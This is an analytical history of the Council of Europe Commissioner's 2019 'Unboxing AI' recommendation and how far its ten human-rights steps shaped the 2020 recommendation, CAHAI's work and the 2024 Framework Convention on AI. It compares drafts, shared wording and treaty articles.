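# "Unboxing AI" and the Council of Europe's path to the AI Framework Convention

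## The 2019 recommendation and the bodies that could act on it

"Unboxing Artificial Intelligence: 10 steps to protect Human Rights" is a recommendation to European governments on how to keep artificial intelligence (AI) within human rights law. Dunja Mijatović, then the Council of Europe's Commissioner for Human Rights, published it on 14 May 2019. On 17 May 2024, the Council of Europe adopted its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, the first binding international treaty on AI. A recommendation by governments, a feasibility study and long negotiations preceded the treaty, and HUDERIA, a non-binding guide to assessing the risks and impacts of AI systems, followed it. It is hard to establish how much of Mijatović's text reached these later documents, partly because the Commissioner has no vote in the bodies that make treaties.

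### Who can do what in the Council of Europe

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation in Strasbourg, founded by ten states in 1949. It had 47 members when Mijatović published her text and has 46 now, having expelled Russia in March 2022. It is separate from the European Union, although all 27 EU states belong to it. Unlike the EU, which passed its AI Act in 2024, the Council of Europe cannot pass laws that directly bind companies and people in its member states. Its strongest tool is the treaty, which each state can choose whether to join. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights, which the European Court of Human Rights enforces.

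The Council of Europe's founding Statute (1949) gives decision-making power to the Committee of Ministers, in which each member state's foreign minister, or a deputy, has one vote. The Committee concludes treaties and addresses recommendations to governments. The Parliamentary Assembly (PACE), now made up of national parliamentarians, debates and advises. It can ask the Committee for a treaty, but PACE has pointed out that nobody can start drafting one until the Committee formally approves.

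The Commissioner is not part of this chain. The Council of Europe (1999) set up the office in Resolution (99) 50 as an independent, non-judicial institution that promotes human rights and points out shortcomings in national law and practice. The Parliamentary Assembly elects the Commissioner for a single six-year term from three candidates proposed by the Committee of Ministers. The Commissioner may write to governments directly, report to the Committee and publish recommendations, but may not take up individual complaints. Mijatović took office on 1 April 2018, so her term ended a few weeks before the Committee adopted the treaty.

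Expert committees, which the Committee of Ministers can create for a particular purpose, do much of the drafting. They study a question and propose a text, but they do not adopt anything with legal effect for states. *Algorithmic accountability*, by the digital rights organisation Access Now, describes the next stage for the draft that became the governments' recommendation of 2020. Once the experts had finished, their draft went to a committee of government representatives, who could propose changes and additions to the Committee of Ministers. Wording proposed by experts therefore has to pass both of these committees, and wording proposed by a Commissioner has to be taken up by the experts first.

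### How far each text binds a state

A Commissioner's recommendation is not binding. Under the 1999 resolution, states must supply the information a Commissioner requests in good time. But the resolution rules out any general reporting system, so governments do not have to report regularly on what they did with the advice, and the Commissioner has to review their progress instead. Mijatović did so in May 2023 in the Council of Europe's follow-up text, *Human rights by design*, where she found that states had acted on some of her points but without a consistent approach.

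Recommendations of the Committee of Ministers are not binding either, as the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts* confirms, but they have much more authority. Adopting one requires a unanimous vote of the representatives who vote, and those votes must also make up a majority of all the representatives entitled to sit. The Committee may then ask governments what they have done about it. Some governments enter formal reservations when they cannot or will not comply fully, which the Council of Europe's *Roundtable on Regulation in the 21st Century* treats as a sign of these texts' authority. The same source describes how the states that implemented the Schengen Agreement on open borders committed themselves by treaty to follow the principles of a 1987 recommendation on police use of personal data. A treaty can therefore incorporate a non-binding text, and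 when it does so openly, it names the text.

Once a treaty is in force, it binds the states that have ratified it. Signing only announces an intention to ratify. The Framework Convention takes effect after five parties ratify it, including three Council of Europe member states, according to the encyclopedia entry *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. By October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU, which is not a member state. The treaty was therefore not in force. For now, it differs in legal force from the Commissioner's advice mostly in what it will do if more states join.

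### The ten steps

Mijatović's office prepared the 2019 recommendation with two outside experts, the digital rights lawyers Nani Jansen Reventlow and Jonathan McCully, who also did research for the 2023 follow-up. Mijatović addressed the text to member states but added that its principles concern anyone who influences how an AI system is developed or used. She defined an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system that takes in data from machines or people, builds models from it, by hand or automatically, and derives recommendations, predictions or decisions from those models. This definition covers a fairly simple scoring tool in a welfare office as well as a system that learns.

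The press release, the Council of Europe's *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019), lists the ten areas in the same order as the recommendation. In substance Mijatović asked states to do the following:

1. **Human rights impact assessment:** check how a system may affect people's rights, before and during its use.
2. **Public consultations:** consult the public at least when buying a system and when assessing its impact.
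3. **Private sector:** make companies respect human rights standards, in line with the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.
4. **Information and transparency:** let people know when an AI system plays a part in decisions that seriously affect them.
5. **Independent oversight:** set up or empower bodies that check whether AI systems comply with human rights.
6. **Non-discrimination and equality:** prevent discriminatory results, with particular care for groups at higher risk.
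7. **Data protection and privacy:** keep the processing of personal data by AI systems within the law and within strict limits.
8. **Expression, assembly and work:** guard freedom of expression, freedom of assembly and association, and the right to work against harm from AI.
9. **Remedies:** give people whose rights an AI system has violated an effective way to complain and obtain redress.
10. **AI literacy:** teach officials, judges, police, oversight bodies and the general public how AI works and what it can do to rights.

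Much of this is standard guidance that few governments would object to in principle, but some passages are firmer. Mijatović wrote that no AI system should be too complex for humans to review and scrutinise, and that authorities should not use systems that fail this standard. Taken literally, this rules out a whole class of systems, however useful they are. She did not say how much review is enough, so a government could read the rule as a near-ban on opaque machine learning or as a duty to keep good records.

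She wanted oversight bodies to be independent of both the authorities and the companies they supervise, and able to investigate on their own initiative and intervene when they find a violation or a risk of one. In the 2023 follow-up she specified that a supervisory authority should be able to suspend an AI system once it has established a violation. She also insisted that responsibility for a violation always rests with a natural or legal person (a human being or an organisation), even if nobody ordered the particular act, so nobody can use the machine's decision as an excuse. She called for strict regulation of facial recognition, with clear legal limits on its use, but not for a general ban.

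The 2019 recommendation does not call for a treaty. Its demands for legislation are addressed to national parliaments, and the press release describes steps that "national authorities can take". According to an overview of AI work by the Council of Europe (2020), the parliamentary assembly published a report in September 2020 arguing for a binding international instrument. Crediting the Commissioner with the idea of the treaty would therefore require evidence from outside the recommendation, though the recommendation may have influenced the treaty's content.

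Nor did Mijatović present the content as new. She built on four earlier Council of Europe texts, as well as on work by other international organisations:

- the ethical charter on AI in judicial systems, which the organisation's commission on the efficiency of justice adopted in December 2018;
- the guidelines on AI and data protection of January 2019, from the committee that looks after the organisation's data protection treaty;
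- the Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the Manipulative Capabilities* (2019), a warning from February of that year about algorithms that manipulate people;
- an expert study of the human rights dimensions of automated data processing.

All four sources were readily available to later drafters in Strasbourg, and the governments had adopted the declaration themselves. The expert study came from the same branch of the organisation that later prepared the governments' 2020 recommendation. If a later text resembles Mijatović's on transparency, for example, its drafters may have drawn directly on her sources.

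### From Helsinki to the treaty

Three days after she published, the foreign ministers met in Helsinki and agreed to examine whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, as the Council of Europe's *Foreign ministers legal framework for artificial intelligence is a priority* reports. Her text probably did not prompt that decision, because governments were already considering the subject and three days was very little time for it to influence ministers, unless governments had seen a draft. In February, Finland, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, had held a conference with the organisation in Helsinki on AI and human rights, the programme of which is the Council of Europe's *Governing the Game Changer* (2019). The ministers also had a report by the Secretary General on the organisation's future before them at their session, according to the Council of Europe's *A shared responsibility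 for democratic security in Europe* (2019).

On 11 September 2019 the Committee of Ministers acted on the Helsinki decision by giving a mandate to a new body, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI). It was to complete a feasibility study and produce the potential elements of a legal framework, after broad consultation, by the end of 2021. Its voting members were government representatives, with one vote per state, although news items called it a committee of experts. The Commissioner, the Court and the parliamentary assembly could each send a representative without a vote, and internet companies and civil society groups could attend as observers.

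The Committee of Ministers told CAHAI to take account of existing legal instruments and of work by other Council of Europe bodies. That instruction covers the 2019 recommendation, without naming it, along with dozens of other texts. The mandate also provided for only five three-day plenary meetings over the whole period and one and a half secretariat posts. These limits gave CAHAI good reason to borrow from existing work, but they do not show whose work it used.

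Its successor, the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI), was responsible for negotiating the treaty, according to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI and human rights (CoE process)*. A draft was already public when Mijatović wrote her 2023 follow-up, but she noted that it was still unclear whether the treaty would require states to set up supervisory authorities, as she had asked in 2019.

| Date | Event |
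|---|---|
| 14 May 2019 | The Commissioner publishes the 2019 recommendation. |
| 17 May 2019 | Foreign ministers in Helsinki agree to examine a legal framework for AI. |
| 11 September 2019 | The Committee of Ministers sets up CAHAI. |
| 8 April 2020 | The Committee of Ministers adopts its recommendation on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems, CM/Rec(2020)1 (the 2020 Recommendation). |
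| 17 December 2020 | CAHAI adopts its feasibility study. |
| December 2021 | CAHAI completes its proposed elements for a legal framework, and its mandate ends. CAI takes over. |
| 17 May 2024 | The Committee of Ministers adopts the Framework Convention. |
| 5 September 2024 | The treaty opens for signature in Vilnius. Ten parties sign, including the EU, the United Kingdom and the United States. |
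| November 2024 | CAI adopts HUDERIA. |
| 15 May 2026 | The EU becomes the first party to ratify. |
| 15 June 2026 | Albania becomes the 21st signatory. |

### A test for influence

The dates in that table show only that an earlier text could have influenced a later one. For example, the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies, adopted AI principles on 22 May 2019, eight days after Mijatović published "Unboxing AI", and the two texts define an AI system in very similar terms. Both definitions probably come from the drafts of an OECD expert group, which had been working on the wording for months, so it is unlikely that the OECD copied hers.

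A citation is better evidence because it shows that the drafters of the later text, or at least someone in their secretariat, knew the earlier one. They may still have taken nothing from it, since official documents often list related work out of courtesy or for completeness.

A passage that repeats the distinctive phrasing of an earlier text, with or without a citation, shows that somebody used that text or a common draft. CAHAI's mandate is a clear example. The ministers' Helsinki decision awkwardly places the words "potential elements on the basis of multi-stakeholder consultations" before the legal framework they belong to, and the mandate repeats the phrase with only the word "broad" added. Both texts also refer to "human rights, democracy and the rule of law", but this is not evidence of a connection, because the Council of Europe uses that formula in nearly everything it issues.

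Similar provisions in different words are the most common kind of resemblance and the hardest to interpret. If both the 2019 recommendation and the treaty provide for remedies, the reason may be that the European Convention on Human Rights has guaranteed an effective remedy since 1950. A match is stronger evidence of influence when the provision is unusual, such as the rule against systems too complex for human review, and when none of the four earlier texts contains it. The recommendation could also have influenced the treaty without citations or shared wording, because the Commissioner's representative could speak at CAHAI's meetings and a remark there might have changed a draft.

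## Drafts, citations and shared wording in the texts of 2020

Work on the 2020 Recommendation began well before Commissioner Mijatović published "Unboxing AI". The Council of Europe's *Draft Recommendation of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2018) is dated 12 November 2018, six months before her text. It comes from MSI-AUT, a committee of experts on automated data processing and AI. If an idea appears in both texts, the experts did not get it from her publication. They may have shared a source with her, or she may have taken it from them.

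The governments adopted the final version on 8 April 2020 as the Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2020). It deals with "algorithmic systems", applications that sort or infer data, or make recommendations or decisions, often using mathematical optimisation. The term covers roughly what Mijatović called AI systems, so the texts can be compared despite their different vocabulary.

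### What the experts had before May 2019

The 2018 draft already contained much of what looks like the Commissioner's influence. The experts wanted any decision that an algorithm takes or supports, and that significantly affects human rights, to be "identifiable as such". This is the core of Mijatović's step 4, on transparency. The experts also wanted people to have a right, which could not be waived, to contest such decisions before a competent authority and have them remade without relying on the algorithm. States were to provide judicial and non-judicial remedies and remove practical barriers to them, which covers most of her step 9. Like her step 3, the draft based companies' duties on the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights.

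The experts went further than she did on some points. They wanted relevant technology developed with public funds to be open source, under the slogan "public money, public code", and they wanted judges to take part in oversight when necessary. The adopted text included neither proposal.

The Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019) reproduces the experts' final draft, of November 2019, as its appendix. In the opinion, the committee responsible for the organisation's data protection treaty commented on that draft. The table compares the three versions.

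| Subject | November 2018 | November 2019 | April 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Decisions identifiable as algorithmic; publicly funded technology open source | Open-source rule gone; trade secrets must not prevent transparency | As in 2019, and decisions also traceable |
| Oversight | Independent expert review, with judges where necessary | Supervisory bodies to have the resources and authority to investigate; judges no longer mentioned | As in 2019 |
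| Procurement | Impact assessment before purchase | No purchase if secrecy frustrates the assessment | Secrecy should not inhibit the assessment; no bar on purchase |
| Remedies | Court and out-of-court procedures; right to contest cannot be waived | As in 2018, with more stress on equal access and independence | As in 2019 |
| Opaque systems | Refusal possible if the harm would be too grave | Refusal required if opacity makes human control impractical | As in 2019, but addressed directly to states |

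### What the experts added

The best evidence for the Commissioner's influence is in the passages on impact assessment. In the November 2019 draft, assessments are to set out "measures, safeguards and mechanisms for preventing or mitigating" risks. If a risk cannot be meaningfully mitigated, the system "should not be implemented or otherwise used by any public authority". An authority already using the system must stop at least until it has dealt with the risk, and must remedy any violation immediately. Authorities should not buy a system if trade secrets "frustrate the implementation of a meaningful human rights impact assessment".

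Mijatović's step 1 follows the same sequence in very similar words, including the rule against buying from suppliers who refuse to waive secrecy. The November 2018 draft contains none of the wording quoted above, so the experts added it during the following year, and her text was public for roughly the second half of that time. Coincidence is unlikely, because a general commitment to human rights would not lead two groups of drafters to the same rule about suppliers' trade secrets. Either the experts took the wording from her, directly or through somebody else, or she took it from a draft they wrote after November 2018.

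The rule on opaque systems is weaker evidence of borrowing. Mijatović had written that no AI system should be too complex for humans to review, and none of the four earlier Council of Europe texts she built on is an obvious source for a rule that strict. In 2018 the experts' only ground for refusing a system was the gravity of the harm. A year later they also wanted states to refuse certain systems when "human control and oversight become impractical". The idea is close to hers and the dates make borrowing possible, but the wording is different, and the experts had worried about opacity from the start.

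Other evidence also suggests that the experts were not systematically bringing their text into line with hers. The 2018 draft singled out facial recognition as a technology that needs care, but the experts had dropped the reference by November 2019, even though she called for strict regulation of it. On oversight, they moved only part of the way towards her position. They gave supervisory bodies the authority to investigate but, unlike her, did not require them to be independent of both the authorities and the companies they supervise.

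A new phrase did not necessarily come from her, either. The experts put "informational self-determination", a person's control over data about them, at the top of their section on data. The phrase is not in the 2018 draft, but Germany's constitutional court had used it in 1983, and the European Court of Human Rights took it up in 2017 in a case about the publication of Finnish tax data. Ideas about data protection could also reach the experts more directly. According to the data protection committee's opinion, its scientific expert, Alessandro Mantelero of the Politecnico di Torino, attended every meeting of MSI-AUT to keep the draft consistent with existing standards.

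### Who asked for the changes

The public could comment on the draft until 19 August 2019, and the experts planned to review the comments in September, according to the Council of Europe's *Invitation to comment by 19 August 2019* (2019). Access Now submitted comments jointly with the Wikimedia Foundation, the organisation behind Wikipedia. Their stated aims included aligning parts of the draft with other Council of Europe statements, "in particular by adopting the language" of the Commissioner's recommendation. The draft that the experts finished in November contains wording close to the recommendation's, although some of it may predate their comments.

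Access Now did not list the sentences it had proposed when it described the submission publicly. It did describe four main requests, and the later texts show what became of them:

- **Freedom of assembly.** Access Now wanted the text to address this right explicitly and pointed to the chilling effect of digital tracking. The final draft and the adopted text name the right among those at risk. They warn about tracking in general but do not connect it to assembly.
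- **Mandatory impact assessments with independent review.** The request concerned all systems that public authorities deploy. The experts made assessments mandatory, and required independent review of them, only for high-risk systems, though in the private sector as well. Independent expert review had been in the 2018 draft.
- **Research that considers marginalised groups.** The final draft matches this request almost word for word. It has a clause, absent in 2018, requiring that the interests of "marginalised and vulnerable individuals and groups" be "adequately taken into account and represented".
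- **Human rights due diligence by companies.** The experts added a paragraph telling companies to follow a standard framework "to avoid fostering or entrenching discrimination", which is also Access Now's phrase. Access Now wanted the text to keep this duty separate from the impact assessments that states owe. That did not happen, because the adopted text still expects companies to carry out impact assessments too.

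Access Now may not have taken its requests on research and due diligence from the Commissioner, because it also drew on the Toronto Declaration, a 2018 statement on discrimination in machine learning that it had led with Amnesty International. If the experts added those two passages at Access Now's request, it is more plausible that Access Now also got the Commissioner's language into the text, but this would not prove it. The experts could equally have read "Unboxing AI" themselves, since it was a prominent publication from their own organisation.

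The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), an observer in the expert committee, was pleased with the Recommendation and wrote that it incorporated most of ECNL's suggestions, listing five passages as examples (ECNL, 2020). Under one of these passages, companies should consult consumer associations, human rights advocates and regulators. Most of that sentence was already in the November 2018 draft, where it covered only complaint mechanisms, and the experts later extended it to the design and use of the systems. ECNL may have asked for the extension, or it may have proposed the original sentence at an early meeting, but the list alone is not enough to tell which.

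ECNL was also disappointed on two points. It had wanted explicit references to consulting civil society and human rights organisations when states make laws on algorithmic systems and when they carry out impact assessments. The adopted text asks states to consult "all relevant stakeholders" on laws and to carry out assessments "consultatively". Mijatović's step 2 had also asked for public consultation at the assessment stage, so neither she nor ECNL got a firm commitment on that point.

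### What changed after the experts had finished

The experts finished their draft on 4 November 2019, and it went to the steering committee of government representatives. The most specific rule it shared with the Commissioner's text, that an authority should abandon a purchase if it cannot get the information it needs, was removed over the next five months. The adopted Recommendation states only that confidentiality and trade secrets "should not inhibit the implementation of effective human rights impact assessments". Most of the other wording close to step 1 remained, including the rule against using a system whose serious risks cannot be mitigated.

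The adopted version also drops every use of the word "meaningful", which occurs about a dozen times in the November draft, applied to consultation, contestation and risk mitigation among other things. It often has "effective" or "full" instead. An editor or lawyer probably preferred terms with a clearer legal sense. The change also removed some of the overlap with Mijatović's wording, so a comparison that uses only the adopted text will underestimate how close the drafters came to it.

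The influence of the data protection committee's opinion of 21 November 2019 is well documented. The committee suggested consultation sector by sector, and the adopted text provides for consultation "at sector level where appropriate". It warned about data taken out of context, and the drafters added "decontextualised use" to the list of risks. It pointed out that a company's own employees can be a security risk, and the adopted text covers "their own staff" as well as third parties. In each case there is a dated request, a text without the words and a later text with them. The committee also objected that the duty to assess impacts was narrower than in data protection law, but this had no effect.

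There is no request concerning the Commissioner, apart from Access Now's general one. The 2020 Recommendation never names her or "Unboxing AI" and refers only to existing "norms, standards and recommendations". The drafters treated other texts the same way. The 2018 draft listed seven earlier recommendations of the Committee of Ministers by number, and the drafters removed all seven references from the adopted version, so the omission of the Commissioner's text is not evidence of a snub.

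### CAHAI's case for a treaty

Unlike MSI-AUT, CAHAI had to decide whether Europe needed new law. It answered in the Council of Europe's *Feasibility Study* (2020), which starts from the position that existing human rights law applies to AI. CAHAI therefore saw "no legal vacuum", but found gaps.

One gap is that existing rights are too general for people to know what they can demand when an AI system is involved. The right to a fair trial, for example, could include a specific right to examine and challenge evidence produced by an AI system. Lawmakers could also build on the ban on discrimination by requiring developers to look for and reduce unjust bias throughout a system's life. CAHAI argued that without such provisions, judges in different countries may read the same right differently.

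CAHAI named other principles that had no explicit legal guarantee: human control, technical robustness, transparency and explainability. It noted that the data protection treaty helps only where a system processes personal data. It also thought that the law paid too little attention to the competence of developers and to harm to society as a whole, such as damage to elections. An individual can go to court over a violated right, but it is much less clear who can do so over a weakened democratic process. CAHAI argued that these gaps leave developers uncertain about their duties, which can hold back useful innovation.

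CAHAI believed that voluntary ethics guidelines could not fill the gaps because compliance depends on goodwill. It relied on a report it had received from two independent consultants, Marcello Ienca and Effy Vayena, who reviewed 116 documents on ethical AI. They found that the guidelines agree on general principles but disagree sharply about what to do in practice. Transparency was the most common principle, for instance, but it was unclear whether it meant publishing source code, opening up training data or something else. Only just over half of the documents mentioned respect for human rights.

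CAHAI then weighed several legal forms:

- A protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights could add rights that the Strasbourg court enforces, but only against states that ratify it.
- Governments could amend existing treaties, such as the one on data protection, but each of these has a limited subject.
- A new convention could set out specific duties for AI.
- A framework convention would lay down broader principles and leave more of the detail to states.
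- Recommendations and guidelines are easier to adopt and revise but bind nobody.

It favoured combining a binding instrument, either a convention or a framework convention, with non-binding ones for particular sectors and for practical guidance.

On 22 October 2020, eight weeks before CAHAI adopted the study, the Parliamentary Assembly adopted seven reports on AI. In one of them, on democratic governance, it proposed that the Committee of Ministers support a legally binding instrument, possibly a convention. Mijatović had not asked for a treaty. CAHAI described the Assembly's report as "of significant relevance" to its own study and cited it again to support its finding of legal gaps. The foreign ministers had already put a legal framework on the agenda in May 2019, so the idea did not come from the Assembly alone.

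### How the study refers to the Commissioner

In the five chapters before its finding of legal gaps, CAHAI refers to the Commissioner three times. Paragraph 7, on definitions, groups her with two other Council of Europe bodies that describe AI generically as a set of sciences, theories and techniques, but omits her more precise definition of an AI system. Footnote 16 adds her recommendation to a list of background documents, after seven Assembly reports. Paragraph 61 summarises her text in two sentences, one of which lists the ten areas.

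These references prove little more than that CAHAI or its secretariat knew the recommendation. Paragraph 61 is part of a survey of the Council of Europe's work on AI that also covers youth policy and local authorities, so leaving out the Commissioner would have been odd. CAHAI commented on the value of the Assembly's report but not on the value of her text. When it argued that the law fails to secure transparency and human control, it cited its own consultants' reports, the research group AlgorithmWatch and the European Commission, but not her recommendation.

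The study is also stricter than the 2019 recommendation in one respect. CAHAI suggested that states consider bans or moratoriums, which it called red lines, where no safeguard is adequate. Its examples include remote biometric recognition that risks leading to mass surveillance, whereas Mijatović had not gone as far as recommending a ban on facial recognition.

Shared wording is a less reliable test for this study than for the 2020 Recommendation, because parts of the study read like translations. CAHAI puts the 2020 Recommendation's definition of algorithmic systems in quotation marks, but where the adopted text has "gathering, combining, cleaning", the study has "collecting, grouping, cleaning". A second quotation has "acquisition" instead of "procurement". Somebody probably drafted these passages in French, the organisation's other official language, and then translated them into English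 without checking the original. The study also twice calls the Commissioner's text "10 measures" instead of "10 steps", which matches "mesures" in the French title. If even explicit quotations changed this much, an unacknowledged borrowing from the Commissioner's text could also have lost its distinctive English wording.

If a provision is specific enough, its content is a better guide to its source than its wording. CAHAI wrote that the principles Ienca and Vayena had identified could inform its thinking about a legal framework, so their report is enough to explain general commitments to privacy, fairness or transparency. It is a poor explanation for detailed rules on purchasing or evidence, because they found that the guidelines differed on practical detail.

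The rule against buying from secretive suppliers can help trace the sources of later texts, because governments left it out of the 2020 Recommendation. A later drafter who included it probably took it from the Commissioner's text or the experts' unadopted draft. Mantelero and ECNL both knew that draft and took part in CAHAI's work. Mantelero wrote CAHAI's analysis of existing treaties, and ECNL represented the Council of Europe's conference of international NGOs.

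## The ten steps compared with the treaty

CAHAI ended its work with a proposal for what a treaty should contain, *Possible elements of a legal framework on artificial intelligence* (Council of Europe, 2022), which it adopted on 2 December 2021. The proposal was stronger than the eventual treaty on several points. CAHAI wanted the same rules for public authorities and companies, and a right to human review when an authority uses an AI system to make or inform a decision about someone, unless there were overriding reasons against it. Where feasible, it also preferred to give individuals some direct rights rather than only place duties on states.

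The treaty adopts none of these ideas in full. It creates duties only for states and lets each state choose how to deal with companies. Human review appears only in the official commentary, as an example of a safeguard. The text became weaker on these points during CAI's negotiations, after the experts had made their proposal.

### Who negotiated

The Committee of Ministers instructed CAI to write a framework convention of general principles that would also be "conducive to innovation". The 46 member states negotiated it with the EU and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. According to the treaty's explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), 68 representatives of civil society and industry took part as observers. The European Commission negotiated for the EU, and its delegation included people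 from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions.

The Council of Europe deliberately opened the talks to states on other continents. CAHAI had recommended a text that states outside Europe could join, and pointed to the organisation's cybercrime convention, which then had 66 parties. Vladislava Stoyanova, a legal scholar at Lund University, argues in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* that the negotiating context affected how the treaty covers authorities and companies.

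CAI published several drafts in 2023. After the first reading, its chair prepared the *Consolidated Working Draft of the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which combined provisionally agreed provisions with the chair's proposals. The draft of 18 December 2023 recorded the results of the second reading, when delegations still had reservations on every provision. They therefore settled the final wording in the months before the Committee of Ministers adopted the convention on 17 May 2024.

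### No mention of the Commissioner, but a copied passage

Neither the treaty nor its explanatory report names the Commissioner. The report lists the instruments the negotiators took into account, including the 2020 Recommendation, the Parliamentary Assembly's resolutions, the OECD's principles and the EU's AI Act. Governments, parliamentarians or the EU had adopted everything on that list. The list also omits the ethical charter for courts and the data protection guidelines that Mijatović had built on, so the drafters did not single her out for omission. Some wording close to hers could still have reached the drafters through the 2020 Recommendation.

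Paragraph 18 of the explanatory report closely follows a passage in *Human rights by design*, Mijatović's 2023 follow-up, without citing it. Both texts list the same seven areas in which AI is used, in the same order, from welfare benefits to targeted advertising and the selection of online content. Both contain the phrases "decisions on the creditworthiness of potential clients" and "staff recruitment and retention processes". Both then warn of damage to social justice, to trust between citizens and government, and to elections or democratic processes, also in the same order.

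The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Mijatović published her version a year before the treaty's adoption, so the drafters probably took the passage from her, although both could have used an earlier working paper. But the passage only describes risks, it comes from the follow-up rather than the 2019 recommendation, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation of the treaty. The match is therefore good evidence that somebody working on the commentary had read her later work, but weak evidence that her ten steps shaped the articles.

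Both texts also state that a remedy must be capable of directly remedying the "impugned" situation. This overlap is weaker evidence because the wording is close to a standard formula of the European Court of Human Rights that any lawyer in Strasbourg would know.

### Ten steps, article by article

The table compares the 2019 recommendation with the official text of the Framework Convention. A step counts as weakened if the treaty covers the subject but a state could comply with it while doing clearly less than Mijatović asked.

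| Step in 2019 | Treaty article | Result | Main difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Human rights impact assessment | 16 | Weakened | States must provide for risk assessment but have wide freedom over the method and the systems covered |
| 2. Public consultations | 19 | Weakened | Public debate on "important questions", with no duty to consult on a particular purchase |
| 3. Private sector | 3(1)(b) | Weakened | Each party chooses how to address companies |
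| 4. Information and transparency | 8, 14(2), 15(2) | Weakened | Depends on context and risk; no rule against systems too complex to review |
| 5. Independent oversight | 26 | Weakened | Independence required, but no express power to stop a system |
| 6. Non-discrimination and equality | 10, 18 | Kept | Adds a duty to work towards overcoming inequalities |
| 7. Data protection and privacy | 11 | Weakened | Relies on laws that already apply; sets no specific limits on processing |
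| 8. Expression, assembly and work | 4, 5(2) | Weakened; right to work absent | Protects public debate and the forming of opinions; no article on assembly or work |
| 9. Remedies | 14, 15 | Kept | Includes complaints and the information needed to contest a decision |
| 10. AI literacy | 20 | Kept | Covers the whole population and people who assess risks |

The results for data protection and remedies are the most debatable, because both articles depend heavily on law that already binds each state. Remedies count as kept because Article 14 adds a practical requirement that, when a system can significantly affect human rights, the people affected must be able to get enough information to challenge a decision that relied substantially on it. Article 17 only forbids states to discriminate when they implement the treaty, so it is not another match for the equality step.

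Article 19 of the AI treaty, on public consultation, probably does not derive from Commissioner Mijatović's recommendation on the same subject. CAHAI suggested modelling the provision on Article 28 of the Council of Europe's 1997 convention on biomedicine, which calls for public discussion of the questions that biology and medicine raise, and the result has much the same structure. Article 19 concerns debate in society at large, whereas Mijatović wanted authorities to consult the public when they buy an AI system and when they assess its impact.

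The treaty's definition of an AI system also resembles Mijatović's, but the drafters say they took it from the OECD's revised definition of November 2023.

The treaty omits two of Mijatović's most distinctive rules. She had written that no system should be too complex for human review. According to the treaty's explanatory report, even a system's designers often cannot trace exactly how it reached a result, and transparency in such cases is a matter of degree. The treaty also has no rule against buying from suppliers who withhold information, which Mijatović called for again in 2023. It covers public procurement, but states are to balance transparency against trade secrets and other interests.

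Article 26 makes oversight mandatory, which was still uncertain when Mijatović wrote her follow-up. States must set up or designate at least one effective mechanism that works independently and impartially and has the necessary powers, expertise and resources. She had asked for full formal and functional independence, but the explanatory report allows states to place oversight functions within government bodies. One state might decide that its authority only needs the power to write reports, while another might let its authority suspend a system.

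The treaty has no article on the right to work. Its preamble mentions "employment and labour" among wider concerns, and Article 4 obliges states to keep AI consistent with their existing human rights obligations, which can include labour rights. The treaty does not mention facial recognition. CAHAI had still proposed that the treaty allow for bans, and had again mentioned biometric surveillance. Article 16 requires each party to assess whether to ban or suspend uses it considers incompatible with human rights, but leaves the decision to that party. A government that considers live facial recognition in public places compatible with human rights therefore does not have to restrict it under this article.

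### How far states had acted by 2023

Mijatović's follow-up helps explain this pattern because it describes what states had done while CAI was negotiating. She prepared it partly through a March 2023 exchange with 30 heads and senior representatives of national human rights bodies. It has separate chapters on seven of the ten steps, all except those on equality, on data protection, and on expression, assembly and work.

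- **Impact assessment:** In 2022 the Netherlands became the first member state to require human rights impact assessments, and their publication, before public institutions use algorithms to evaluate people or make decisions about them.
- **Public consultations:** Several governments had consulted the public on AI strategies. No state appeared to have done so on AI and human rights specifically, or on buying or deploying a particular system.
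- **Private sector:** 21 of the 46 states had national action plans on business and human rights, but few of these plans explicitly addressed AI.
- **Transparency:** Helsinki and Amsterdam had launched public registers of AI systems in 2020, and Greece had passed a law requiring public bodies to keep one.
- **Oversight:** Spain was setting up a separate AI agency. Elsewhere there was a tendency to rely on data protection authorities, which in her view rarely had the expertise or mandate for other human rights.
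- **Remedies:** Courts had begun to act. In 2020 a court in The Hague overturned a law that allowed the government to use a risk model to look for welfare fraud, and an English appeal court found the legal basis for police facial recognition insufficient.
- **AI literacy:** The Netherlands and Ireland offered courses, but such courses mostly dealt with general concepts instead of human rights law.

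The treaty is weaker than Mijatović's recommendation on consultation about particular systems, mandatory impact assessment and rules for companies, the three areas where states had done least. It comes closer to what she asked for on remedies and literacy, where states already had courts and courses to build on. Governments may have been unwilling to bind themselves to things they were not doing. Waiting for the treaty may also explain some of their inaction, since Mijatović suspected that some states were putting off laws on companies until the EU and the Council of Europe had finished theirs. She insisted that negotiations did not suspend states' existing duty to protect people from abuses by companies.

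### A choice of rules for companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to private actors working on their behalf, such as a contractor that runs a benefits system. For all other private actors, Article 3(1)(b) obliges each party to "address risks and impacts" in a way that fits the treaty's purpose. A party must declare how it will do so, either when it signs or when it ratifies. It has two options:

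- It can apply Chapters II to VI of the treaty to private actors. These chapters contain the principles, remedies and rules on risk management.
- It can take "other appropriate measures". According to the explanatory report, these do not have to include new legislation and may be administrative or voluntary.

The choice would matter in a case like one in Mijatović's follow-up, in which a Finnish tribunal found that a bank's automated lending decisions were discriminatory. Under the first option, a state's measures for such a bank must give customers enough information to contest a decision that seriously affects their rights. Under the second, the state could rely on guidance or a voluntary industry code, provided that this addresses the risks in line with the treaty's purpose. Existing equality law would still protect the customer, but the treaty might add very little.

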